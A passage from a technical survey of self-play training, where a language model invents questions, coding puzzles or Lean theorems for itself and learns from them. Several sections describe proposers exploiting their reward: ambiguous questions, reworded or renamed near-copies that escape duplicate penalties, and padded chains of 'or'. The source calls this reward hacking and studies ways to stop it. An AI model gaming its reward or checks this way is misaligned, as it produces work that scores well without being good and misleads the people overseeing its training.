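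The twin-language scores are also weak evidence about whether the gate helps such a system learn. Gated runs scored between 0.60 and 0.63, while the better ungated run scored 0.58. With 150 test problems, each score has a standard error of about 0.04, so this difference could easily be due to chance.

### What a gate leaves to the reward

Pu and colleagues' main result in Python is that the gate mattered more for keeping training stable than the choice between rewarding true outputs and rewarding mere agreement. With the gate on, switching from true outputs to agreement lowered accuracy by only 0.04. The model ended up with almost no correct answers when the gate was off, even if true outputs were rewarded.

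But all the proposer rewards in the experiments rewarded difficulty and differed only in the reference answer. A proposer rewarded with *s* instead could fill the pool with programs that return their input unchanged. The gate would admit all of them, along with the wrappers that Zhao and colleagues found.

Stable training can also run out of useful puzzles. In Pu and colleagues' strictest setting, fewer than 1% of the puzzles proposed late in training entered the training pool. In the run with true outputs for both roles, the model learned quickly for about 160 steps, then more slowly from old puzzles until about step 440, and then stalled. Letting more proposals into the pool did not supply more useful puzzles. Pu and colleagues suggest occasionally adding tasks from outside, which would bring back some of the human input that Absolute Zero removed.

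A valid puzzle can reinforce a mistake. Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju (2026), in *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?*, trained the same Qwen model to misread "at most 7" as "less than 7". The model then wrote tasks in words, along with programs to compute the answers. If the task was to count the values in [3, 7, 9] that are at most 7, its program would return 1 instead of 2. The program would still run without error and give the same output every time.

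In the first round of one run, the computed answer followed the misreading on all 431 tasks that the researchers could check. After three rounds of training on such answers, the model gave the correct reading at most 3% of the time on test questions where the two readings differed. That rate rose to between 23% and 58% when a copy of the model without the misreading wrote the answer programs. Chauhan and colleagues acknowledge that the first result was almost inevitable, because they had also taught the model to write the mistake into its code.

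Absolute Zero's deduction tasks avoid this problem because the solver sees the program itself and has no description to misread. Its induction tasks include a description written by the proposer, and no part of the system checks whether that description is accurate.

Running code was much better at correcting mistakes about Python itself. Python rounds 54.5 to 54, because it rounds halves to the nearest even number, but the untrained model usually gave 55. On questions of this kind, three rounds of training with answers obtained by running the programs cut the mistake from about 61% of attempts to 4%. In two control runs without such questions, the error rate ended at 37% and 56%.

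Even a correct answer key helps only if the solver sometimes gets the answer right. Chauhan and colleagues trained only on tasks that the solver got right in one to seven of eight attempts. Absolute Zero's proposer similarly earns reward only for tasks that the solver gets right some of the time. Chauhan and colleagues had taught the model to count positions from zero, so it gave the third-smallest number when asked for the second-smallest. It made this error on nearly every attempt. In the first round of one run, the other copy's programs gave the right answer for 395 of 428 such tasks, but only one task passed the filter. After six rounds, the model still made the error 96% of the time.

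## Mathematics questions marked by majority vote: R-Zero

Absolute Zero can check an answer by running a program. Few mathematics questions written in words come with such a check, so R-Zero counts the solver's most frequent answer as correct. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, made the proposer and the solver from two copies of one language model and trained them in turn. Each round has three stages:

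1. The proposer trains for five steps while the solver stays fixed. The solver answers each new question ten times, and *s* is the share of answers that match the most frequent one.
2. The proposer writes 8,000 questions. A filter keeps those on which three to seven of the ten answers match.
3. The solver trains on these questions for 15 steps. An answer earns 1 if it matches the majority-vote label and 0 if it doesn't.

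The proposer's reward is 1 − 2|*s* − 0.5|, the formula that Chae and colleagues tried in Absolute Zero. It is 1 when half the answers match and 0 when they all do. The proposer loses some of this reward if a question is worded like others in the same batch.

### Full reward for an ambiguous question

Suppose the proposer writes this question: "A square garden has sides of 6 metres. The owner doubles its size. What is its new area?" The answer is 72 square metres if "size" means area, and 144 if it means side length. Of the solver's ten answers, five might be 72, four might be 144, and one might be 70 because of a slip. Half the answers match the most common one, so the question earns the full reward.

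| Question | The ten answers | *s* | Reward | Kept for training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 + 2 | All the same | 1.0 | 0 | No |
| Hard but clear | Five right, five different mistakes | 0.5 | 1 | Yes |
| The garden | Five 72, four 144, one 70 | 0.5 | 1 | Yes |
| Clear, but with a tempting mistake | Seven make the mistake, three are right | 0.7 | 0.6 | Yes, with the wrong label |
| Meaningless | All different | 0.1 | 0.2 | No |

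The formula gives little reward to trivial or meaningless questions, and the filter removes questions on which the solver's answers already all agree, as they did in Pu and colleagues' false-consensus runs. But neither can distinguish the garden question from a hard, clear one.

Training on the garden question teaches the solver to answer 72, so its answers agree more often and the question earns the proposer less reward. But the proposer can move on to another ambiguous question, and the solver has only learned which reading to guess.

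Huang and colleagues justify the even split with a mathematical result. The distance between the current solver and the best possible one is at least proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance that an answer earns reward. This lower bound is largest when *p* is 0.5. But with majority-vote labels, the "best possible" solver is the one that always matches the label, even when the label is wrong.

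### Two other reward rules from 2025

*Self-Questioning Language Models* (Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) also uses majority votes. Its proposer earns 1 if some but not all of the answers agree. It earns 0 if no two agree or if all do, as they would on a trivial question. The proposer would still earn 1 for the garden question.

Ambiguity was probably less of a problem in this experiment because the proposer had a narrow topic, such as three-digit arithmetic. Its questions became more complex, going from 563 + 247 − 189 to 384 ÷ (52 × 2) + 7³ − 111 after 20 steps. The model's accuracy rose from 79% to 95% on three-digit multiplication and from 44% to 60% on linear equations. A version rewarded only for the format of its answers reached 83% on multiplication and 55% on linear equations, so most of the gain on linear equations did not depend on the votes.

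For programming problems, Chen and colleagues had the proposer write five tests and rewarded it if the solver's program passed some but not all of them. But if one test is wrong, a correct program passes only the other four, and the proposer still earns full reward.

*Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025) describes a direct contest in which one model plays both proposer and solver. The solver tries to maximise a score, which can come from a verifier or a model of human preferences, and the proposer tries to minimise it. Scores are lowest on questions that no answer satisfies, so the contest rewards the proposer for asking them unless another part of the reward discourages it.

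### Three rounds of gains, then a decline

Huang and colleagues tested R-Zero on seven mathematics benchmarks. The average score of Qwen3-4B-Base, the 4-billion-parameter model that Pu and colleagues also used, rose from 42.58 to 49.07 in three rounds. The score reached only 44.36 when an untrained proposer wrote the questions, so rewarding the proposer mattered more here than in Absolute Zero.

The average on three tests of general reasoning rose from 26.34 to 31.15, although all the training questions were mathematical. The paper's abstract gives a larger gain of 7.54 points, but the scores on the *R-Zero* project page show that this figure includes the mathematics results.

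In the fourth round the mathematics score fell. The labels had been getting worse from the start:

| Round | Mathematics score | Labels that GPT-4o judged correct | Labels that Gemini judged correct | Score with one model in both roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.06 | 79% | 71.0% | 47.31 |
| 2 | 48.44 | 69% | 56.2% | 46.95 |
| 3 | 49.07 | 63% | 48.8% | 45.57 |
| 4 | 46.52 | – | 42.2% | 43.89 |

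When a single model wrote and answered the questions, its score peaked after one round. Its labels were also worse, and only 32.6% were correct by the third round. Huang and colleagues suspect that a model is overconfident about questions it has written.

Huang and colleagues doubt that wrong labels were the main cause of the decline. The smallest model they tested, with 0.6 billion parameters, peaked in the first round, when 70.6% of its labels were correct, while the 4-billion-parameter model was still improving at 48.8%. But the small model's score first fell in the second round, when only 53.4% of its labels were correct, which weakens the contrast. They suggest that training on self-written data may also have made the models' output less varied and amplified their biases.

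The proposer's questions seemed to become harder. A fixed solver from the end of the first round agreed with GPT-4o on 59% of the first round's questions and 47% of the third round's. But Huang and colleagues treated GPT-4o's answer as correct for every question, including any that had no correct answer. Badly posed questions would also have lowered the agreement.

### What happened to the questions

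*Questioning the Questions* ran R-Zero for five rounds and had a much stronger model, GPT-5.6-Sol, judge the validity of 200 questions from each round. The share judged valid fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth.

Only 27.6% of the fifth-round questions that passed the filter were valid. Huang and colleagues had expected the filter to improve quality, reasoning that very low agreement often indicates an ambiguous question. But it also removes questions with very high agreement, many of which are presumably clear and easy, and it keeps ambiguous questions that split the answers between two readings. The filter still helped overall in their tests, where removing it lowered the mathematics score from 49.07 to 47.35.

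To test whether invalid questions harm the solver, the researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base on two sets of 1,273 questions. Both sets contained the same 766 valid questions. One also contained 507 invalid questions, and the other contained versions of those 507 that GPT-5.6-Sol had repaired while trying to keep the topic and difficulty the same. The model scored 49.91 after training on the set with the repaired questions and 46.54 after training on the set with the invalid ones.

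The untrained model scored 46.17 on the same benchmarks, so the model learned almost nothing from the original set. About 40% of the questions in that set were invalid, a much smaller share than in R-Zero's fifth round. The test is good evidence that invalid questions contribute to the decline, though some of the difference may be because a stronger model wrote 507 of the questions.

The questions also became repetitive. GPT-5.6-Sol sorted 200 filtered questions from the fifth round by task and setup. The three largest types made up 59.5% of the sample.

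R-Zero penalizes repeated questions, but it detects them by their wording. It uses BLEU, a score based on shared sequences of words, to group similar questions into clusters. Each question then loses reward equal to its cluster's share of the batch. Rewording a question or changing its notation can put it in a different cluster, and this method split the largest type of question into 22 clusters.

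The penalty is much weaker when similar questions are split across clusters. In an invented example, 44 of 100 questions are versions of the same exercise. If all 44 fall into one cluster, each loses 0.44, but if they fall into 22 clusters of two, each loses only 0.02. These questions are close to the copies described earlier, except that the proposer isn't rewarded for the resemblance and only avoids most of the penalty.

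*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) found that R-Zero's questions also became much longer. A measure of the variety of word pairs in the questions fell from 35 to below 20 during the first 50 steps, then rose again, mainly because longer questions contain more different word pairs. Yu and colleagues call this reward hacking and argue that the later questions were harder because they were longer, not because they needed deeper reasoning. Their graphs show length and difficulty rising together, which fits this explanation but does not prove it.

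### R-Quest's two checks

*Questioning the Questions* also presents a remedy, R-Quest, which checks whether each question is valid and whether it is new.

The validity check begins before self-play. GPT-5.6-Sol labelled questions from five rounds of R-Zero as valid or invalid and supplied answers to the valid ones. The researchers trained the solver on 1,943 of these questions to give either an answer or the word INVALID. The solver received a reward of 1 for a correct answer or a correct rejection, and a penalty of 0.5 for rejecting a valid question.

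During self-play, the solver then assesses each new question nine times. If more than half of its responses are INVALID, the proposer's reward is 0.5 minus the fraction that are INVALID. For example, if seven of the nine responses reject the garden question, the proposer gets 0.5 − 7/9 = −0.28. If only four reject it, the question passes, and an even split between the answers 72 and 144 can still earn 0.5, the highest reward in R-Quest.

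For the novelty check, a frozen copy of the original model compares each question with eight others chosen at random from the batch. If it classifies any of them as the same type of exercise, the question gets no reward. When a share *p* of the batch is the same type as the question, the question passes with a probability of about (1 − *p*)⁸, which is 43% if *p* is 10% and 6% if *p* is 30%. Using 16 comparisons made the questions more varied but lowered the mathematics scores, perhaps because it also removed harder versions of familiar exercises.

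Over ten rounds, R-Quest and R-Zero moved far apart:

| | R-Zero | R-Quest |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics score after ten rounds (untrained model: 46.17) | 34.60 | 51.92 |
| Difference from the untrained model | −11.57 | +5.75 |
| Valid questions in round ten | 49.0% | 94.5% or more |
| Correct majority answers to valid questions in round ten | 2.1% | 54.7% |

By then, R-Zero's majority-vote labels were almost always wrong, even on valid questions. When the researchers removed R-Quest's validity check, the score also collapsed in the later rounds. Without the novelty check, the score fell more gradually and stayed above the untrained model's.

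R-Quest does not use a stronger model during self-play, but in every round, 10% of the solver's training data comes from the set labelled by GPT-5.6-Sol, to keep the solver from forgetting how to reject invalid questions. GPT-5.6-Sol also judged the validity of R-Quest's questions in the evaluation. If it misses some kind of flaw, the solver may have learned to miss it too, and the evaluation would not reveal this. The benchmark scores don't have this weakness, since they come from problems with known answers.

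The solver also rejects many valid questions. On held-out questions from R-Zero, it rejected 86.4% of the invalid ones after ten rounds, but its average accuracy across valid and invalid questions was 72.9%, which implies that it wrongly rejected about 40% of the valid ones. R-Quest still improved, perhaps because the proposer can always write more questions.

### Human examples as anchors

Yu and colleagues' own system, R-Few, adds human-written questions from a 1% or 5% sample of WebInstruct, a collection of 232,000 questions and answers from the web. The proposer sees up to five of these questions before writing each new one, and the solver trains on both human-written and generated questions. The proposer's reward formula is the same as R-Zero's, so the examples can influence what it writes, but it gets no extra reward for copying them.

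R-Few's questions stayed about the same length and kept their variety. With the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 and the 5% sample, R-Few averaged 56.7 on nine benchmarks, compared with 53.7 for R-Zero and 56.0 for a model trained on all of WebInstruct. With the 4-billion-parameter version, R-Few scored 50.7, below the 54.3 of the model trained on all of WebInstruct.

These results do not show how much of the gain comes from better generated questions, because the solver also learned directly from the human ones. Training the proposer did contribute, since the larger model's mathematics average fell from 71.0 to 68.0 without it.

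### Measuring variety by meaning

*R-Diverse* (2026) compares the reasoning that questions require and keeps a record of questions from earlier rounds. According to *Questioning the Questions*, it uses one outside model to write a program that solves each question and another to measure how similar the programs are. Two differently worded versions of an exercise should produce similar programs. When R-Quest's developers reimplemented R-Diverse, its best mathematics score in five rounds was 49.82, compared with 49.10 for R-Zero and 51.64 for R-Quest.

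Mishra (2026), in *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems*, rewards the proposer for exploring neglected areas of mathematics. The system, Prism, divides about 12,500 human-written problems into 128 clusters by meaning. It assigns each generated question to the nearest cluster and keeps a running count of visits, in which recent visits weigh more. The reward is

difficulty score × (1 + 5*e*^(−visits to this cluster ÷ average visits)).

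The difficulty score peaks at 1 when 75% of the solver's answers agree, and it is zero if fewer than 50% or more than 90% do. The score is multiplied by 6 for a question in an unvisited cluster, but by only about 1.25 for a question in a cluster with three times the average number of visits.

The higher target makes evenly split questions less rewarding but does not exclude them. The garden question, with 50% agreement, has a difficulty score of 0.375. It would earn 2.25 in an unvisited cluster, while a clear question with 75% agreement would earn 1.25 in the crowded cluster. Prism therefore discourages repetition more than ambiguity. Mishra reports that Prism scored 3.98 points higher than R-Zero on AMC, a set of competition problems, and 3.68 points higher on Minerva, another benchmark.

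### Asking several solvers

The proposer's reward in R-Zero shrinks when the solver becomes confident, even if the solver is wrong. *Beyond Uncertainty* (Selvendran and Zhang, 2026) therefore adds a reward for disagreement between three solvers. Two are the same Qwen model with different amounts of randomness in their answers, and the third is a Llama model. Each solver answers a question ten times, and the system compares each solver's most frequent answer. The disagreement score is 0 if all three answers match, 0.58 if only two match and 1 if they all differ. The system adds half of this score to a reward for uncertainty across all 30 answers.

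This can expose a mistake that one model makes consistently and another does not. But an ambiguous question can also make the solvers disagree. If two of them settle on 72 for the garden and the third settles on 144, the proposer earns an extra 0.29.

The new reward raised the average on three competition benchmarks from 44.35 to 45.69, but the score on GSM8K, a set of easier word problems, fell by 0.60. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because its proposer trained for one more round than R-Zero's. Selvendran and Zhang ran only that one round with the new reward, so they did not test whether the reward prevents a later collapse.

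### Replacing the vote with a trained judge

*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) replaces the vote with a judge that scores each answer between 0 and 1. The judge is a reward model, trained on pairs of answers to score the preferred one higher. The solver's reward is the judge's score, and the proposer's reward is 1 minus the average score, less a penalty for repetition.

A fixed judge may stop being useful once the solver outgrows it, so J-Zero keeps training the judge. Letting it learn from its own opinions could reinforce its mistakes. Chu and colleagues instead use pairs in which the way the answers were produced suggests which should be better:

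- **Solver against proposer:** both answer the same question, and the judge learns to prefer the solver's answer because only the solver has trained to answer well.
- **Parts against whole:** the proposer splits a question into parts, the solver answers each part, and the proposer combines the results. The judge learns to prefer this to the solver's direct answer.

They checked these assumptions with an outside model, Claude Opus 4.8. It preferred the solver's answer to the proposer's in 87.9% of decided comparisons at first and about 66% later. It preferred the combined answer in only 21.1% of comparisons in the first round and in fewer than half until the fourth, though this later rose to between 70% and 80%. So for the first three rounds, most pairs of this kind trained the judge on the wrong preference.

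J-Zero nevertheless improved through all ten rounds, while R-Zero peaked after two in the same study. On benchmarks with checkable answers, Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 54.38 with J-Zero and 49.64 with R-Zero. J-Zero with a fixed judge still averaged 52.72, so replacing the vote accounts for about two thirds of J-Zero's advantage. Training the judge mattered more on open-ended tasks such as creative writing, where it raised the average from 16.37 to 20.81.

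The proposer still earns the highest reward for questions to which every answer is poor, including unanswerable ones. J-Zero limits the damage by training the solver on questions whose answers vary widely in score. This would exclude an unanswerable question whose answers all score low, but an ambiguous question might remain if the judge gives higher scores to answers that assume one reading.

### How much each remedy helped

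The remedies all draw on something beyond the model being trained:

| Remedy | Outside help | Gain over R-Zero in mathematics, in points |
|---|---|---|
| R-Quest | Labels from GPT-5.6-Sol | 2.5 |
| R-Few, with 5% of WebInstruct | About 11,600 human examples | 2.7 |
| R-Diverse | Two models that write and compare programs | 0.7 |
| Prism | 12,500 human-written problems and a model that compares meanings | 4.0 on AMC, 3.7 on Minerva |
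| Disagreeing solvers | A Llama model | 1.3 on competition problems |
| J-Zero | A ready-made reward model | 2.8 |

The studies used different sets of benchmarks, so small differences between rows mean little. Only the figures for R-Quest and R-Diverse come from the same tests. Results over many rounds are more informative, because R-Zero also looked successful for its first three rounds. R-Quest and J-Zero both reached their best average scores in round ten.

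## Theorems invented as practice for a prover: self-play in Lean

R-Zero's training went wrong partly because no program could check its answers, but a program can check the proof of a theorem. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs, and its proof checker tests whether every step of a proof follows. Barring bugs in Lean, a proof that passes establishes the theorem as written.

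A theorem written in Lean may not be the one that was intended. In *STP*, Dong and Ma (2025) examined 20 statements that their system had failed to prove, taken from LeanWorkbook, a collection of about 89,000 statements translated into Lean from ordinary mathematical language. Thirteen of the 20 were not provable, in some cases because the original problem had left out an assumption. A theorem can also be true only because its premises contradict each other, since contradictory premises imply everything. For example, if the premises are that *x* is above 3 and below 2, Lean will accept a proof that 1 = 0.

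Lean also does not check whether a theorem is worth proving. *Learning Formal Mathematics* (Poesia, Broman and colleagues, 2024) points out that the rules of mathematics do not determine which statements to work on, so mathematicians have to decide.

When a proposer is rewarded for making that decision, Lean rules out some degenerate tasks. A formal statement has only one reading, and an unprovable one earns no reward under the compromise rule because its solve rate is zero. But Lean doesn't rule out trivial theorems, needlessly complicated ones or copies, since they all have valid proofs.

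### The Self-play Theorem Prover

Dong and Ma's system, the Self-play Theorem Prover (STP), uses one language model as both proposer and solver. In expert iteration, the usual alternative, a model attempts a fixed set of statements, trains on the proofs that pass, and tries again. Progress stalls when the remaining statements are too hard. At one stage of an experiment with Isabelle, another proof checker, only 131 of 2.5 million attempts at unproved statements succeeded. The solver proved at least 47% of the proposer's theorems, so it had far more proofs to learn from.

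Each round of STP has four steps:

1. The proposer sees a theorem that the solver has proved, together with the proof and a lemma (a smaller result) used in it. It writes a new, related theorem.
2. The solver makes 32 attempts at each new theorem and at each statement in the collection that it has not yet proved.
3. The solver trains on its correct proofs, except those of statements that it proves at least half the time.
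4. The proposer trains on the best of its own theorems.

To choose the best theorems, the program keeps those that the solver proved in at least one but no more than a quarter of its attempts. The proof must use the lemma that the proposer was shown. The program then divides the length of each theorem's shortest proof by the length of its statement and discards the 20% of theorems with the lowest ratios, since a long statement with a short proof is probably needlessly complicated.

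Finally, it matches every unproved statement in the collection to the most similar new theorem. Theorems with more matches get more weight in the proposer's training, up to about three times the average. Dong and Ma added this weighting because, in early experiments, the proposer drifted towards algebraic manipulation even when it started from number theory.

The length filter removes a fifth of the theorems regardless of their overall quality. If most of them become convoluted, most of the convoluted ones will survive.

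STP proved 28.5% of LeanWorkbook, compared with 13.2% for the best earlier system, which used expert iteration. From their check of the 20 statements, Dong and Ma estimate that only 39% to 69% of the collection is provable. Training the final model on proofs of the invented theorems as well as on LeanWorkbook proofs also raised its score on miniF2F, a separate set of high-school problems, from 58.3% to 61.2%.

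Dong and Ma picked out three of the invented theorems to show their quality. One generalises the sum of a particular geometric series by replacing a fixed number with a variable. Another starts from the fact that *n* − 1 divides *n*^*k* − 1 with no remainder, and states only that the remainder is at most 1. This is true but weaker than the fact the solver already had, and Dong and Ma concede that it is "somewhat unusual".

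### A guide to judge the theorems

Dong and Ma also worked on a successor, Self-Guided Self-Play (SGS). In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue that a proposer whose reward depends only on the solve rate will eventually exploit that reward, and that earlier experiments were too short to show it. SGS adds a third role, a guide that scores each proposed theorem. All three roles start as copies of DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model already trained extensively on Lean.

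The external target is a fixed set of 3,323 theorems, ranging from school to undergraduate level. To assemble it, the team used other provers to remove easy theorems and those they could disprove, and then had GPT-5 mini remove any that looked unprovable. In each round, the proposer sees every target that the solver has not yet proved and writes one simpler, related theorem for it. The solver makes eight attempts at each target and each new theorem. The proposer earns

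reward = (1 − *s*) × guide's score.

The first factor drops to zero if no attempt succeeds, or if the solve rate is among the highest 30% in that round. The guide gives up to 5 points for relevance to the target, up to 2 for a simple conclusion and 1 for having no unnecessary premises. If it rates the conclusion as highly complex, the whole score is zero. Some invented cases show how this works:

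| Proposed theorem | Successful attempts | 1 − *s* | Guide's score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and useful for the target | 2 of 8 | 0.75 | 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 | 5.25 |
| Clear but unrelated | 2 of 8 | 0.75 | 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 | 3 |
| Related but highly complex | 1 of 8 | 0.875 | 0 | 0 |
| Simply worded target with its variables renamed | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 + 2 + 1 = 3 | 0 |

The reward multiplies difficulty by the guide's score, so difficulty cannot make up for a score of zero. It can make up for a mediocre score, and the unrelated theorem still earns more than half as much as the useful one. The guide also still gives a renamed copy 3 points. The copy earns no reward only because the solver cannot yet prove the original, so this protection depends on showing the proposer unsolved targets.

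The team looked for flaws in the theorems proposed during a long trial run, then wrote instructions telling the guide to mark down theorems with those flaws. The guide does not learn during training, so it is best prepared for tricks its designers had already seen. Its instructions don't mention contradictory premises, for example. Bailey and colleagues expect a fixed guide will not be enough for the hardest problems, because the kind of practice that helps will change as the solver improves.

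### Chains of "or"

When the researchers removed the guide, the proposer kept its other instructions, but its reward was only the first factor. After about 4 million attempts by the model, over 80% of the proposer's theorems had conclusions made of alternatives joined by "or", compared with under 10% of the targets. The average conclusion grew to nearly ten times the length of those in the targets. With the guide, both figures stayed close to those of the targets.

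An invented example of such a theorem is "For every whole number *n*, either *n*² + 1 is prime, or *n* is a multiple of 3, or *n*² + *n* is even." The last part is always true, so the theorem is true, and the other two parts are only distractions. Chains of "or" probably earn high rewards because one provable part is enough to make the whole theorem provable, while each extra part makes the provable one harder to find. The proposer can thus adjust the difficulty without any new mathematics, much as it could by lengthening the numbers in a multiplication.

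One target was a theorem about the side lengths of a triangle. The proposer trained with the guide wrote a version that assumed the sides were in order of length, which is one of the cases a proof of the target has to cover. The proposer trained without the guide wrote a convoluted set of alternatives.

The guide's instructions explicitly penalise these chains, so its success in preventing them is unsurprising. A fairer test is whether the solver proves more of the targets.

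### What the hacking cost

Bailey and colleagues counted the targets that each version had proved at least once, and fitted an S-shaped curve to the count to estimate how many targets the version would eventually prove with unlimited training. They compared each version with ordinary training, in which the solver practises only on the targets.

| Version | Proposer sees unsolved targets | Proposer learns | Guide | Result |
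|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | Yes | Yes | Yes | Ceiling of 67.1% |
| No guide | Yes | Yes | No | Ceiling of 65.5% |
| Frozen proposer | Yes | No | No | Worse than both, but better than ordinary training |
| No targets shown | No | Yes | No | No better than ordinary training |

The guide raised the ceiling by 1.6 percentage points, or about 50 theorems. The researchers advise caution about differences below 1.1%, because the fitted ceiling varied by about that much when they left out a random half of the data. The guide's gain is only slightly above that threshold, and leaving out the last 30% of the full system's run lowered its ceiling by about as much (1.6%). Neither check measures how much the results would vary if the team repeated the training.

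The full system had proved more targets than the version without the guide at every point in training, which is better evidence that the guide helps. But this lead began before the chains of "or" became dominant, so some of the benefit may come from the guide's preference for relevant theorems. In that case, the hacking itself reduced performance by less than 1.6 points.

The version without the guide also kept most of self-play's advantage over ordinary training. The full system's ceiling was 7% higher than ordinary training's. If this means percentage points, ordinary training would level off at about 60%, and the version without the guide kept about three quarters of the gain. If the 7% is a relative increase, it kept closer to two thirds.

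So in this experiment the hacking wasted practice without ruining the solver. R-Zero did much worse and ended far below its untrained model. One likely reason for the difference is that SGS's solver kept practising on the targets whatever the proposer did, and Lean kept wrong proofs out of the solver's training data. The measure could also hide a loss of skill, because a target stays in the total once it has been proved, even if the solver can no longer prove it.

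Hiding the targets from the proposer hurt the results more than removing the guide. The proposer was then given only a general request for an interesting theorem. It learned to write many theorems that were hard for the solver, but practising on them did not help the solver prove more targets. This test is stricter than those in the Absolute Zero and R-Zero papers because it compared self-play with a solver that was already practising on the targets, whereas those papers mostly compared it with the untrained model.

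The full system also overtook STP after about 1 million attempts. After 6.3 million, it had proved more of the targets than a 671-billion-parameter version of the same prover did with four attempts at each. This shows how far a small model can get with practice, though the comparison is uneven because the small model had by then made well over a thousand attempts at each unsolved target.

### A proposer that does not learn

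In SGS, freezing the proposer worked less well than training it on an exploitable reward, even though the trained proposer produced chains of "or". The solver soon mastered the theorems the frozen proposer could produce, and the supply of useful new ones shrank.

AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem prover, nevertheless succeeded with a fixed proposer. Google DeepMind (2024) reports that the system kept training during the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad on variations of the contest problems that it had generated itself. Together with a geometry program, it solved four of the six problems, which Nature Asia (2025) equates with a silver medal. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) reports that AlphaProof learns from millions of related variants when it works on the hardest problems. According to Bailey and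 colleagues, a fixed Gemini model generates these variants.

A fixed proposer may suit AlphaProof better than SGS because AlphaProof can draw on millions of variants of one problem and stop when it has a proof. SGS ran for about 200 rounds on thousands of targets, with one new theorem per unsolved target in each round, so it depended more on a proposer that could keep up with the solver.

A learning proposer can also stop earning reward because the solver's attempts become too similar. Bailey and colleagues trained the solver with CISPO, an algorithm that, like GRPO, compares each attempt with others at the same problem. The solver's proofs soon became almost identical from one attempt to the next. It then proved nearly every theorem either always or never, and the proposer earned nothing in either case. Self-play did no better than CISPO alone. The main experiments avoided this by training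 the solver only on correct proofs of theorems that it proved in at most half its attempts.

### CompassPlay rewards the direction of learning

SGS relies on a model's opinion of whether a theorem is useful. *CompassPlay* instead estimates how practice on a task would change the solver. When a model trains on a solution, the training algorithm computes a gradient, a list of numbers that shows how to adjust each of the model's parameters. CompassPlay computes one gradient for a verified solution to the new task and another for solutions to reference tasks, which represent what the solver is supposed to learn. The proposer's reward is the cosine of the angle between them:

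reward = (*g*_task · *g*_ref) ÷ (‖*g*_task‖ × ‖*g*_ref‖).

The numerator multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds the results, and the denominator is the product of their lengths. The reward is 1 if the gradients point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Suppose a model has only two parameters and the reference gradient is (3, 4). A task with the gradient (4, 3) gets a reward of 24/25 = 0.96, and one with (4, −3) gets 0.

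Dividing by the lengths stops the proposer from raising its reward by finding tasks with large gradients. Without the division, a task with the gradient (8, 6) would earn twice as much as one with (4, 3), although the two gradients point in the same direction. As in Absolute Zero, a task also has to be one that the solver gets right in some but not all of its attempts.

The researchers first tested this reward in Absolute Zero's coding system, using the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder. The reference tasks were 32 mathematics problems with known solutions, which the proposer never saw. The scores are average percentages late in training:

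| Proposer's reward | Coding | Mathematics | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0 | 48.0 | 1 |
| Difficulty, as in Absolute Zero | 56.9 | 47.7 | 3 |
| Gradient alignment | 58.4 | 50.4 | 3 |

Alignment beat the difficulty reward by 1.5 points in coding and 2.7 in mathematics. The mathematics result is less certain, because the three alignment runs had a standard deviation of 2.9. Alignment also takes time to compute gradients, and when both methods had used 69 hours of GPU time, it led by only 1.0 point in coding and 0.7 in mathematics. It still used much less compute than a version of SOAR, which trains a copy of the solver to measure progress directly.

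### Copies of the seed

For theorem proving, the researchers adapted SGS and its 3,323 targets, but made two changes that together created the incentive to copy described earlier. They showed the proposer a seed, a target the solver had already proved, and they took the reference gradient from the solver's proof of that same seed.

By the 75th round of training, 96% of the eligible theorems were near-copies, sharing more than 80% of their symbols and words with the seed. With the difficulty reward, the rate had fallen below 1% by round 40. In a separate check at round 39 that ignored the names of theorems and variables, 77.5% of the theorems differed from the seed only in those names. Such copies would have earned nothing in SGS, because its seeds were unproved, but here the solver could prove them.

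The remedy was to multiply the reward by a novelty factor, 1 − *J*, where *J* is the overlap between the new theorem and its seed. *J* is the number of distinct symbols and words that appear in both, divided by the number that appear in either. A near-copy with an alignment of 0.98 and an overlap of 0.9 now earns 0.098, less than the 0.18 earned by a more original theorem with an alignment of 0.3 and an overlap of 0.4.

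With this factor, the copying rate stayed below 0.5% from round 60 to round 150. Overlap in wording is a weak test of novelty, as R-Zero's penalty for repetition showed, and a proposer could reduce the overlap by renaming every variable. The proposer had not learned to do this by round 40, when the check that ignores names found that 1% of theorems were pure copies. The paper reports no such check for later rounds.

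After 150 rounds, the version with the novelty factor had proved 2,031 targets, compared with 2,010 for the difficulty reward. It had reached 2,010 by round 93, using 40% less computing time. The 21 extra theorems and the 40% saving reflect the same small lead. The saving looks larger because when progress is slow, a version that is slightly ahead reaches any given total much earlier. Each of the Lean results also comes from a single training run.

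The researchers then tested the two parts of the reward separately:

| Proposer's reward | Near-copies at round 115 | Average lead over the difficulty reward, in targets proved |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment only | 71% | +3.1 |
| Novelty only | 0% | −7.9 |
| Alignment × novelty | 0% | +13.6 |

Even the proposer that mostly wrote copies did no worse than one rewarded for difficulty. In these runs, the solver proved about ten fewer theorems out of some 2,000 with copying, a difference small enough to be chance. As in SGS, the solver also kept practising on the unsolved targets. Rewarding novelty alone prevented copying just as well, but a theorem can easily differ from its seed and still be useless.

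### When more theorems means more mathematics

Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, ask what a proposer could achieve in principle. They treat all theorems as points in a network, with two linked only if every prover of a given kind would have a similar chance of proving either. The proposer starts from theorems with known proofs and moves at random to linked ones. The solver can prove many of these because they are about as hard as the ones already proved, and it then trains on the new proofs.

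Chen and Li prove that the number of theorems the solver can prove grows exponentially if the network is infinite and well connected. Well connected means that, for any finite group of theorems, at least a fixed fraction 1/κ of the group's links lead outside it. The solver must also learn its training theorems reliably, failing on a share ε smaller than 1/(2κ²). The guaranteed minimum then grows in each round by a factor of

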